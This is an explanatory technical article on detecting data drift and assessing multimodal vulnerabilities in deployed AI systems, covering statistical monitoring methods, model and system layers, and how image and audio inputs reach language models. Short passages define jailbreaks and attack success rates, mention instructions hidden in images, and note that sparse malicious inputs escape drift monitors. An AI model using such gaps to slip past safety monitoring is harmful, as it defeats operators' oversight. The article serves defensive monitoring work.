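# Drift Detection and Multimodal Vulnerability Assessment for Deployed AI Models

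## Deployed models, drift and multimodal systems: the basic ideas

Drift detection checks whether the data reaching a machine-learning model still resemble the data used to test it. Multimodal vulnerability assessment measures how easily someone can cause misbehavior in a multimodal model, which accepts images, sound or video as well as text. Both address the problem that tests done before release describe the model, its surroundings and its users only as they were at the time.

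In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays. They used 239,235 X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system serving Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after the arrival of COVID-19. Patients with the new disease began to appear in the images in March 2020. Kore and colleagues warn that, in general, a classifier that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal may label a disease absent from its training data as normal.

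If the hospital replaces the classifier with a chatbot that accepts X-rays and answers questions about them, the patients can still change, but so can the chatbot. Its supplier may install a new version, rewrite its standing instructions or loosen a filter. Outsiders can also invent new attacks, such as hiding instructions inside an image, which make the chatbot less safe even if the patients and the software haven't changed. The inputs, the system and the attacks change at different times, and a method that detects one kind of change may miss the others.

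### Kinds of drift

Write X for an input, such as an X-ray, and Y for the right answer, such as the diagnosis. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which inputs arrive and how often. P(Y|X) describes how likely each answer is, given the input. Their product is P(X,Y), which also equals P(Y) P(X|Y), the form used in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023). With diagnoses as the answers and images as the inputs, P(Y) describes how common each diagnosis is, and P(X|Y) describes how likely each image is, given the diagnosis. Drift is a change in any of these distributions over time.

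Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a classifier errs on 4% of adult X-rays and 20% of children's, and a new children's ward raises the share of children from 10% to 40%. The overall error rate climbs from 5.6% to 10.4%, although the right reading of each image is what it always was. In symbols, a fixed model f with loss function ℓ has the average loss

R = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

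and covariate shift alters only the weights P(x). Had the new ward brought in easier patients, R would have fallen. A harmful shift is one that raises R, or some other measure of error or harm, by more than a stated tolerance.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. In a winter wave of pneumonia, more patients have the disease, but a lung with pneumonia looks the same as it did in summer. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has a 24% chance of having pneumonia in summer, when 5% of patients have the disease, and a 60% chance in winter, when 20% do. A model that learned from summer data will therefore underestimate the probability of pneumonia in winter patients with the shadow.

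In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, after which an applicant with the same income and debts has a different risk of default. P(Y|X) can also change under label shift, as the pneumonia example shows. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* distinguishes the two by P(X|Y), which stays the same under label shift but changes along with P(Y|X) under concept drift. Concept drift can also leave P(X) unchanged, in which case comparing inputs alone will not detect it.

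Real events usually cause several kinds of drift at once. COVID-19, for example, brought new kinds of images, changed the mix of diagnoses and gave familiar-looking shadows a new likely explanation.

Drift terminology is also inconsistent. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) noted this and proposed formal definitions, but they had limited effect. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists several names for a change in P(Y|X) alone, including "real concept drift", "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "population drift". Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, apply "concept drift" to a change in the inputs, the labels or the link between them, and Kore and colleagues use "data drift" just as broadly. Anyone comparing two studies therefore has to check which quantity changed in each.

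Drift also varies in how it develops over time. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) gives the example of a newspaper reader whose interests change overnight when she is assigned to write about meat prices in New Zealand, which is sudden drift. If she slowly becomes interested in buying a flat and reads more and more property news, the drift is gradual. Early in a gradual drift, the few new cases are easy to mistake for random noise. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds equipment failure as a cause of sudden drift, and separates gradual drift from incremental drift, in which the old pattern passes through a series of intermediate ones. Recurring drift brings back an old pattern, as each flu season does, so a hospital that collects its comparison data only in summer can expect an alarm every winter.

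### The layers of a served system

A machine-learning model is a function with learned parameters. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, points out that the model is often a small part of a larger software system. Other programs prepare the inputs, choose which model answers and pass the output on. If a software upgrade changes how X-rays are rescaled before they reach the classifier, the classifier can fail even though it hasn't changed.

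For large commercial models, Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the possible changes into three layers:

- **Model layer.** The weights, meaning the learned numbers. A provider changes them by further training, by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or by quantisation (storing the numbers at lower precision).
- **System layer.** The system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), safety classifiers, document retrieval, access to tools, the routing rules that pick a model for each request, and limits on computation.
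- **Surface layer.** Differences between the chatbot app and the endpoint, the network address at which the provider serves the model to other programs. Swapping one model for another in mid-conversation also belongs here.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) draws the main boundary in the same place, with weights belonging to the model and a stored system prompt and a retrieval database belonging to the system. The boundary matters for safety tests because a change on either side can alter behaviour. A stricter filter turns answers into refusals without changing the weights, and a new routing rule can send hard questions to a cheaper model.

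xAI's Grok 4 provides an example. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) put a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science to the model through two channels, the website and the endpoint for programs, and recorded scores in which a high number meant validation. In October 2025 the website's scores ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later they sat between 70 and 75, with a mean of 71.0, although xAI had documented no new version. Scores through the endpoint averaged 24.8 both times. The steady endpoint suggests that the cause lay outside the weights. Elon Musk had reposted a message about updated system prompts, but xAI published nothing official, so the explanation remains an inference. Someone who had tested only the endpoint would have noticed no change.

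Product names add to the difficulty because the same name may point to different snapshots, or fixed versions of a model, over time. Abraham and Bucknall cite the name "deepseek-chat", which has worked continuously since May 2024 while the model behind it moved through several versions. Such a change is called a silent update if the provider does not disclose it.

### How a language model takes in images and sound

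A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, often several thousand numbers long. The later steps are all arithmetic on vectors, so an engineer can feed the model any input that has been converted into a sequence of vectors of the same length as its embeddings.

In the usual design an image gets there in stages. Take a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and cut it into patches of 14 × 14, the setting that Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, used. That gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches, each holding 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours). A vision encoder, a neural network that has already learned from images, converts the patches into vectors. These vectors usually have the wrong length for the language model and lie in an unrelated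 space, so a small network called a projector translates each of them. The translated vectors then join the embeddings of the user's question in one sequence. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write out the same path, which in slightly simplified notation is:

V = Encoder(x), Z = Projector(V), answer = LanguageModel([Z ; emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q the question, emb(q) the question's embeddings, and the semicolon joins two sequences end to end.

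Lee and colleagues connected an encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, through a projector with 50 million. They trained only the projector. On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, the combined system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. The difference shows that the system used information from the images, though the lower score also shows how well a model can do on such a test from the text alone.

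Lee and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector inside GLM-5.2. This measure is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated directions. It was 0.02 at the input and 0.91 by layer 77. Image content therefore enters the model without being converted into words, and a filter that inspects only the typed question does not examine it.

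Sound is processed in a similar way. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes sampling the sound wave 16,000 times a second and converting it into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound carries in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder condenses the columns sixteenfold, so each final vector covers about 160 milliseconds. Ten seconds of speech begin as 160,000 samples, become about 1,000 columns and reach the language model as about 62 vectors. Video arrives as a series of still frames, with its soundtrack if it has one, and the Qwen Team inserts the time in seconds as ordinary text so that the model can place events in order.

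All of these designs join parts that are already trained, an approach called late fusion. The alternative is to train one model on every kind of input from the start. Shukor and colleagues reserve the word "native" for models trained this way, without a ready-made language model or vision encoder. Others use the word more broadly, so the label alone does not show how a model is built. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also counts designs that feed the output of separate encoders deep into a shared network, and the Qwen Team calls Qwen3.5-Omni native although it has a separately trained audio encoder.

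Early fusion goes further than the other approaches by dropping the encoders. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind model family that includes both designs. Most Gemma 4 models use frozen encoders, but the 12-billion-parameter version maps patches of 48 × 48 pixels directly into the language model's space with a single matrix multiplication. This step uses 35 million parameters, whereas the larger Gemma 4 models use a vision encoder with 550 million. The 12-billion-parameter version processes sound the same way, in raw slices of 40 milliseconds. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another approach, in which the model learns to predict discrete codes for images and sound just as it predicts words. An and colleagues warn that such codes discard fine detail.

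*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a growing shift toward early fusion, though grafted designs remain the norm. Across 457 models, Shukor and colleagues found that early and late fusion performed about equally well for the same computing budget, with early fusion slightly better at small model sizes.

Inside the network, models with and without a separate encoder are even more alike. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave the 12-billion-parameter Gemma the same speech recordings alongside different texts and pictures. The internal representation of the speech barely changed through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, so those layers had in effect become an encoder. For someone monitoring the model, part of the difference is that a separate encoder has an obvious output to record, while in an encoder-free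 model they must first find the layers that do the same job.

### The vocabulary of monitoring

A monitor compares recent data, called the detection window, with reference data, a sample taken when the model was known to work. A two-sample test checks whether both could have come from the same distribution. Badea and colleagues measured the difference between 200 reference X-rays and 200 new ones, then shuffled all 400 images into two random groups 999 times. If the random groups almost never differ as much as the real ones, the monitor raises an alarm.

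The false alarm rate is how often a monitor raises an alarm when nothing relevant has changed. The detection delay is the time, or the number of inputs, between a change and the alarm. Reducing one tends to worsen the other. A larger window of inputs gives a steadier comparison but takes longer to fill. Kore and colleagues note that collecting 4,000 new X-rays takes days at a large radiology provider and months at a small one. Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on fresh data every day, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. With a sequential test, an operator can check the result after every new observation and still control the false alarm rate.

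A drift alarm indicates that something has changed, but doesn't establish that the change is harmful. Badea and colleagues distinguish among changes that a test can detect, changes that affect information the classifier uses, and changes that worsen a particular measure of performance.

### The vocabulary of attack testing

A jailbreak is an input built to make a model produce what its safety training should make it refuse. In a multimodal model, the jailbreak may be in text, images, audio or a combination of them. A safety filter is a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs for harmful content. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. The same answers can yield different rates depending on the judge, which is the person, rule or second model that decides which answers count as harmful. An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises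 with the number of tries. If each independent try works 5% of the time, ten tries give about a 40% chance.

Drift monitors are poorly suited to catching attacks, because an attacker does not need to shift the distribution. If one request in 10,000 carries a malicious image, a window of 200 requests has about a 2% chance of containing even one.

### What "real time" means without labels

In *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) write that how fast "real time" must be depends on the system under control, since a result must arrive while someone can still act on it. That may mean milliseconds for a machine tool and days for a hospital classifier, and even after days the correct diagnosis may not be available. Kore and colleagues note that outcomes can take weeks or months, that expert labelling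 can be too expensive to repeat, and that automatic labelling can go wrong when the patients change. For a chatbot's open-ended responses, there is often no single correct answer to check against.

Ordinary software checks do not fill the gap because, as Naveed and colleagues observe, a system can stay online and return well-formed answers while their quality falls. *CheXstray* (2022) describes a "real-time" monitor for chest X-ray models, meaning one that does not wait for the diagnosis. The monitor tracks the technical data stored with each image, the image's appearance and the model's output scores. On two public collections of X-rays, these signals broadly agreed with the model's measured performance, but the agreement may not hold for kinds of change that those collections do not contain.

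Kore and colleagues suggest using drift detection, which is cheap, to decide when to pay for new labels. A hospital following this advice would have radiologists label a fresh sample of X-rays after detecting drift. Until the labels come back, its staff have evidence that the X-rays have changed but do not know whether the classifier has become less accurate.

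## Mathematical results on comparing new data with old

A two-sample test yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. An operator who raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.05 will raise a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. The power of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when the distributions differ. Tests vary mainly in how they reduce two sets of data to one number, which determines which changes they can detect.

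### Comparing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares a single numerical feature, such as patients' ages. For each value z, let F_old(z) be the share of reference cases at or below z, and F_new(z) the same share of the new cases. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

KS = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

In the earlier example of a new children's ward, the share of children rises from 10% to 40%, so the gap is at least 0.30. With 200 patients in each sample, a gap above about 0.14 raises an alarm at the 5% level. If the operator tests several features, the chance of a false alarm grows with each one. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 14 features, at least one must have a p-value below 0.0036 to raise an alarm.

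Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts the values into B bins and compares the share of cases in each. If bin i holds a share rᵢ of the reference data and sᵢ of the new data, then

PSI = Σᵢ (sᵢ − rᵢ) ln(sᵢ / rᵢ)

The two factors always have the same sign, so every bin that changes adds to the total. For the children's ward, with one bin for children and one for adults, PSI is 0.3 × ln 4 + 0.3 × ln 1.5, or about 0.54.

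*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 required no action and one above 0.25 could mean rebuilding the model. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for a significant change at 0.2. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) calls 0.2 the standard industry setting.

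None of these limits depends on the size of the batch, although small batches produce a high PSI by chance. When nothing has changed, sᵢ and rᵢ differ only through sampling noise, and ln(sᵢ / rᵢ) is close to (sᵢ − rᵢ) / pᵢ, where pᵢ is the true share of bin i. Therefore

PSI ≈ Σᵢ (sᵢ − rᵢ)² / pᵢ

With n new cases and N reference cases, (sᵢ − rᵢ)² has mean pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/N). Dividing by pᵢ leaves (1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/N). The shares pᵢ add up to 1, so the sum over all B bins is (B − 1)(1/n + 1/N). *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) builds on earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo to give the full distribution, in which PSI is roughly (1/n + 1/N) times a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom. Such a variable is the sum of the squares of B − 1 independent standard normal variables.

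With ten bins, a batch of 50 and a reference set so large that 1/N is negligible, the average PSI without drift is 9/50 = 0.18. This is just under the customary alarm line of 0.2, and by the formula, PSI exceeds that line in about 35% of batches. The 35% is approximate because each bin holds only about five new cases, the minimum Karasan and Hekimoğlu consider acceptable. They recommend at least 400 cases in each sample. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million batches of each size, with ten equally likely bins, and counted how often PSI reached 0.25. Their "moderate" shift has a true PSI of 0.1.

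| Batch size | Alarms with no shift | Alarms with a moderate shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

Potgieter and colleagues object that the fixed limit misses moderate shifts in large batches. A bank that tolerates an index of 0.1 might accept those misses. It would have more reason to worry about the first row, where noise causes many of the alarms.

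An operator can instead take the limit from the chi-squared distribution. For a 5% false alarm rate with ten bins, the limit is 0.34 for a batch of 50 cases and 0.034 for a batch of 500. But for a batch of a million, it drops to 0.000017, and the test raises alarms over differences too small to matter.

Empty bins cause a separate problem, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. With ten equal bins, about 5% of batches of 50 leave at least one bin empty. Potgieter and colleagues drop such bins from the sum. Karasan and Hekimoğlu prefer the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each sample with the average of the two.

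### Comparing whole vectors

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features together. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the old and new averages of any function in a chosen class. Nobody has to search through the functions one by one, because a kernel gives the answer directly. A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two data points. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

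k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

where the first two averages cover pairs of different points from the same sample. If nothing has changed, an old point is on average as similar to a new point as to another old one, and the terms roughly cancel. Suppose instead that the old points are 0 and 1, the new points are 3 and 4, and σ is 2. The similarity within each sample is 0.61, the average similarity across samples is only 0.04, and MMD² is about 1.1. With realistic sample sizes, an operator can judge the result by random shuffling, as Badea and colleagues did with their X-rays.

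The kernel determines what the test can detect. A kernel that multiplies x by y compares only the two means, so it would miss a change in spread. With a "characteristic" kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, as *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) explains. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic for vectors of real numbers, according to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). This guarantee applies to the true distributions, and noise in a small batch can still hide a real difference. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the sample size, and two samples of 10,000 points each contain about 200 million pairs.

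### Training a classifier to tell old from new

Another approach is to train a second model for the comparison, which practitioners also call adversarial validation. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label every reference case 0 and every new case 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
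4. Measure its accuracy on the cases set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with coin-tossing.

If the distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. With 200 cases set aside, one that is only guessing reaches 56% about one time in twenty, so a higher score is grounds for an alarm. For a classifier whose true accuracy is ½ + ε, tested on n cases at a false alarm rate α, Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive

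power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − ½Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At n = 200 and α = 5%, a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% triggers an alarm 89% of the time, and one with 55% does so 41% of the time. Setting aside more cases raises the power, but it leaves fewer for training, which tends to lower ε.

The classifier also helps show what has changed, which a p-value alone does not, because the operator can look at the cases it most confidently identifies as new. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having an expert label those cases and checking the deployed model's answers against the labels. Poor answers suggest that the shift is harmful, but the error rate on these cases probably overstates the average for the batch, because they are its most unusual cases.

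### Reducing images and text to fewer numbers

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Testing each separately with a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.0000003, and a single pixel carries little information about the content of the picture. Comparing whole images with MMD doesn't easily solve the problem because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Text is harder still because it isn't numerical.

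Monitors therefore usually compare embeddings or the deployed model's output scores. Rabanser and colleagues compressed small images to 32 numbers with several methods, including random projections and autoencoders (networks that learn to compress an image and rebuild it). They also tried the probabilities that a trained classifier assigned to its ten possible answers. With 32 numbers, the Bonferroni limit is a more manageable 0.0016.

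Many different inputs share the same compressed form, so compression can hide a shift. Rabanser and colleagues expect this to happen rarely by accident, but they do not present their method as a defence against someone who causes it deliberately. Cruder summaries, such as an average, lose more information. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender whose customers change in two ways, one raising their predicted risk of default and the other lowering it. The average prediction can stay the same even though both attributes have shifted.

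### Inferring the mix of answers from the model's outputs

Another advantage of using the model's outputs is that, under certain assumptions, a change in them proves that how often each correct answer occurs has changed, even though nobody has checked any new answers. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls this method black-box shift detection because it needs only the model's outputs, not its internal workings.

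Suppose a classifier flags 90% of X-rays from patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. In summer, when 5% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14% of all X-rays. In winter it flags 26%. If the disease looks the same as before, the classifier's two rates still hold, and the new share q of patients with pneumonia satisfies

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.26

which gives q = 20%. For more than two answers, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations,

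q(ŷ) = Σᵧ p(ŷ|y) q(y)

where ŷ is the model's output, p describes the reference data and q the new data. Lipton and colleagues prove that the outputs keep the same distribution if and only if the label proportions do, provided that:

- the shift is a pure label shift, so that P(X|Y) is unchanged
- every answer in the new data also occurred in the reference data
- the table of the model's answers against the right answers (its confusion matrix) is invertible, which means that the equations have a single solution

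The last condition fails if the classifier flags the same share of sick and healthy patients. If the shares are nearly equal, the condition holds but the estimates are poor. For example, if the classifier flags 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, dividing by the difference of 0.8 enlarges the sampling error slightly. If it flags 55% and 45%, dividing by 0.1 enlarges the error tenfold. An operator can check this condition in advance on labelled data.

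The first two conditions are harder to verify. COVID-19 violated the second, since reference data from before 2020 contained no COVID-19 patients. The first would fail if, for example, pneumonia stayed at 5% but a new X-ray machine caused the classifier to flag 22.6% of healthy patients instead of 10%. The classifier would again flag 26% of all X-rays, and the equation would again give a pneumonia rate of 20%, although the true rate was still 5%. Without the label-shift assumption, a change in a fixed model's outputs proves only that P(X) has changed.

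### When each input looks normal but the combination does not

Tests on separate features compare only the marginal distributions, meaning each feature's distribution on its own. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* that such tests cannot detect a change in how features relate to each other. For a multimodal model, such a change could come from a fault that attaches captions to the wrong images.

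Suppose half of the images show cats and half show dogs, half of the captions read "cat" and half "dog", and 2% of the pairs are mismatched. A software fault then shuffles the captions:

| Image and caption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, "cat" | 49% | 25% |
| Dog, "dog" | 49% | 25% |
| Cat, "dog" | 1% | 25% |
| Dog, "cat" | 1% | 25% |

Half of the images still show cats and half of the captions still read "cat", so PSI is zero for the images alone and for the captions alone. Treating the four image-caption combinations as four bins gives a PSI of 1.87.

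MMD can compare real images and captions, which do not fall into four bins, by using a kernel for image-caption pairs. *Bayesian Learning of Kernel Embeddings* (2016) gives the usual form, k(x, x′) × l(y, y′), where k measures the similarity of two images and l that of two captions. The similarities are multiplied, so two pairs count as alike only if both their images and their captions are alike.

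The same kernel yields the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the MMD between the actual pairs and randomly matched pairs. HSIC measures how strongly captions depend on images, and shuffling the captions brings it down towards zero. It would not detect a fault that gave every cat the caption "dog" and every dog the caption "cat", because the captions would still depend on the images as strongly as before. Comparing old pairs with new ones would detect the swap.

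A classifier can also make this comparison if it can combine the two inputs. Singh used logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each feature. Given image and caption embeddings side by side, it would learn nothing from the shuffled captions, because shuffling leaves the average of every feature unchanged and the best weights, with enough data, are all zero. A neural network could learn which images and captions belong together.

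### Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged

Joint tests can remedy the caption problem, but no improvement in the test will detect concept drift if the monitor has only the inputs and P(X) stays the same. The proof is short:

1. A monitor that uses only inputs is a rule that assigns "alarm" or "no alarm" to each batch x₁, …, xₙ. The rule may draw on embeddings, predictions or confidence scores, since a fixed model computes all of these from the inputs.
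2. The probability of an alarm is the probability of receiving one of the batches to which the rule assigns "alarm".
3. That probability depends only on how often each possible batch of inputs occurs. If P(X) is unchanged and cases arrive independently, every batch is as likely after the drift as before.
4. The probability of an alarm after the drift therefore equals the false alarm rate.

Random shuffling inside the test makes no difference, because the shuffles do not depend on the right answers. Nor does a larger batch help.

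For example, a lender's model might approve applicants with steady jobs, who make up 60% of the total. Of every 1,000 applicants it approves 600, and 30 of those (5%) default. If a rise in interest rates then pushes their default rate to 15%, the model still approves 600, but 90 of them default. The applicants look the same as before, so a monitor that compares new applicants with old ones and has a 5% false alarm rate still raises an alarm on 5% of batches.

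In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) ran a version of this on 1.37 million real loans. He left the applicants' data alone and reversed the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of the loans in a year. All four of his monitors gave exactly the same readings as before. The readings could not have changed unless outcomes had leaked into the monitors, so the experiment mainly confirms that none had.

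Solozobov hopes that disagreement among several models might reveal such drift. If the models are fixed, however, their disagreement is also computed from the inputs, so the proof still applies. The proof would not apply to a model retrained on recent outcomes, because retraining brings in new labels. The joint tests of Pullu and colleagues, which compared inputs together with the correct labels, did detect concept drift in data with an unchanged P(X). If an operator replaces those labels with a fixed model's predictions, the tests can no longer detect pure concept drift.

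Concept drift usually comes with other kinds of drift. A monitor may detect those other kinds, but their size need not match the rise in defaults.

### Large shifts that do no harm

The opposite failure is an alarm over a harmless shift. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives an extreme example with two normally distributed quantities, X and Y, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is ½, so the best prediction of Y is X/2. The mean of X then jumps to 20 and the mean of Y to 10. The old and new inputs barely overlap, so any reasonable two-sample test on X would raise an alarm. But the best prediction of Y is still X/2, and the forecaster's prediction intervals remain as accurate and as narrow as before.

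A much smaller shift, to a mean of 2 for both quantities, did make the predictions worse. The best prediction became X/2 + 1, so the old rule was too low by 1 on average. Solozobov cites the paper as an example of hidden concept drift, but its large shift is the opposite, because P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The example also assumes that the forecaster knows the exact relationship between X and Y. A neural network trained on values near 0 could easily fail at 20.

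In some cases, the size of a shift limits the harm it can cause. Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether the share of any risk category has moved by more than a stated tolerance δ, rather than whether anything has changed at all. If each category keeps its own default rate, the overall default rate can move by no more than δ times the sum of those rates. For ten categories whose default rates average 5%, the rates sum to 0.5, so a tolerance of 2 percentage points limits the change to 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percentage point. This limit assumes that P(Y|X), the default rate within each category, stays the same, which cannot be confirmed from the inputs alone.

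A fault in the data pipeline can break that assumption even when people's behaviour has not changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, consider a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because customers are losing interest, or because a failed database join has replaced their activity counts with zeros. In the second case, many customers recorded as inactive are no more likely to cancel than before.

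Leest and colleagues estimated the model's current F1 score, which combines missed cases and false positives on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave more weight to old, labelled customers who resembled the new ones, a method that assumes P(Y|X) has not changed. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed, and by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the latter case, assuming that the score had not changed gave a smaller error of 0.09.

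## Mathematical results on continuous monitoring

The tests described so far compare one batch of new data with the reference data once, but a monitor repeats the comparison for as long as the model is in use, so false alarms accumulate. The earlier daily test, with its 5% false alarm rate, has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days and a 99% chance within 90 days.

Errors still accumulate when each test uses all the data collected so far, even though consecutive tests then share most of their data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams with a constant average and checked whether a conventional lower bound on that average had risen above it. With a single check at a sample size fixed in advance, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended. With repeated checks,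 the share of streams where the bound had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

The Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% limit equally, giving each of 30 planned tests 0.17%. If the monitoring has no planned end, the operator must divide the 5% into ever smaller shares. If the share for test i is proportional to 1/i², the first test gets 3% and the thirtieth gets 0.003%, so later tests need much stronger evidence. A sequential test keeps a running total of the evidence and does not need to divide the 5%.

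### Cumulative sum charts

The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), the classical sequential method, keeps a score that rises when new observations fit a changed distribution better than the original one. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write the score after observation n as

Mₙ = max(Mₙ₋₁, 1) × p_new(xₙ) / p_old(xₙ)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the observation before and after the change. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches a chosen line. The name comes from the logarithm of the score, which is a running sum.

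Suppose a classifier's error rate may jump from 5% to 25%, and staff check every answer. Each error multiplies the score by 0.25/0.05 = 5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. While the error rate is 5%, the score tends to fall, but the formula raises any score below 1 back to 1 before the next observation. A long run of good performance therefore does not delay the alarm when performance worsens.

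Raising the line makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. With a line at 100, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 cases, and with a line at 1,000 it is at least 1,000. After the jump to 25%, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.225 per case, so the score takes about 20 cases to reach 100 and only about 31 to reach 1,000.

If the operator knows both distributions, no method with the same average wait before a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. But the operator usually doesn't know the new distribution in advance. If the error rate in this example rises to 10% instead of 25%, the score still tends to fall, so the alarm may take a very long time. The operator could estimate the new distribution from a recent window of data, but Shin and colleagues point out that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is also unknown.

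### Betting tests and confidence sequences

A betting test requires only a limit on the acceptable risk, meaning the average loss, such as an error rate. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the risk is above the limit r. In the version that Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use, the gambler's wealth after case t is

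Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − r))

where zₜ is the loss on that case, between 0 and 1. The gambler chooses the stake λₜ, which must lie between 0 and 1/r, before seeing the loss.

With a limit of 0.10 and a constant stake of 2, each error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. At a lower error rate, the gambler loses on average. At an error rate of 25%, the wealth typically grows twentyfold in about 33 cases.

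Ville's inequality limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck. If the risk never exceeds the limit, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the alarm line is 20. The inequality holds because no stopping rule can make a fair or losing game profitable. Gamblers who start with 1 unit and stop on reaching 20 therefore finish with an average of at most 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, those gamblers' money alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The argument holds for a game of any length, so the operator can check the wealth after every case.

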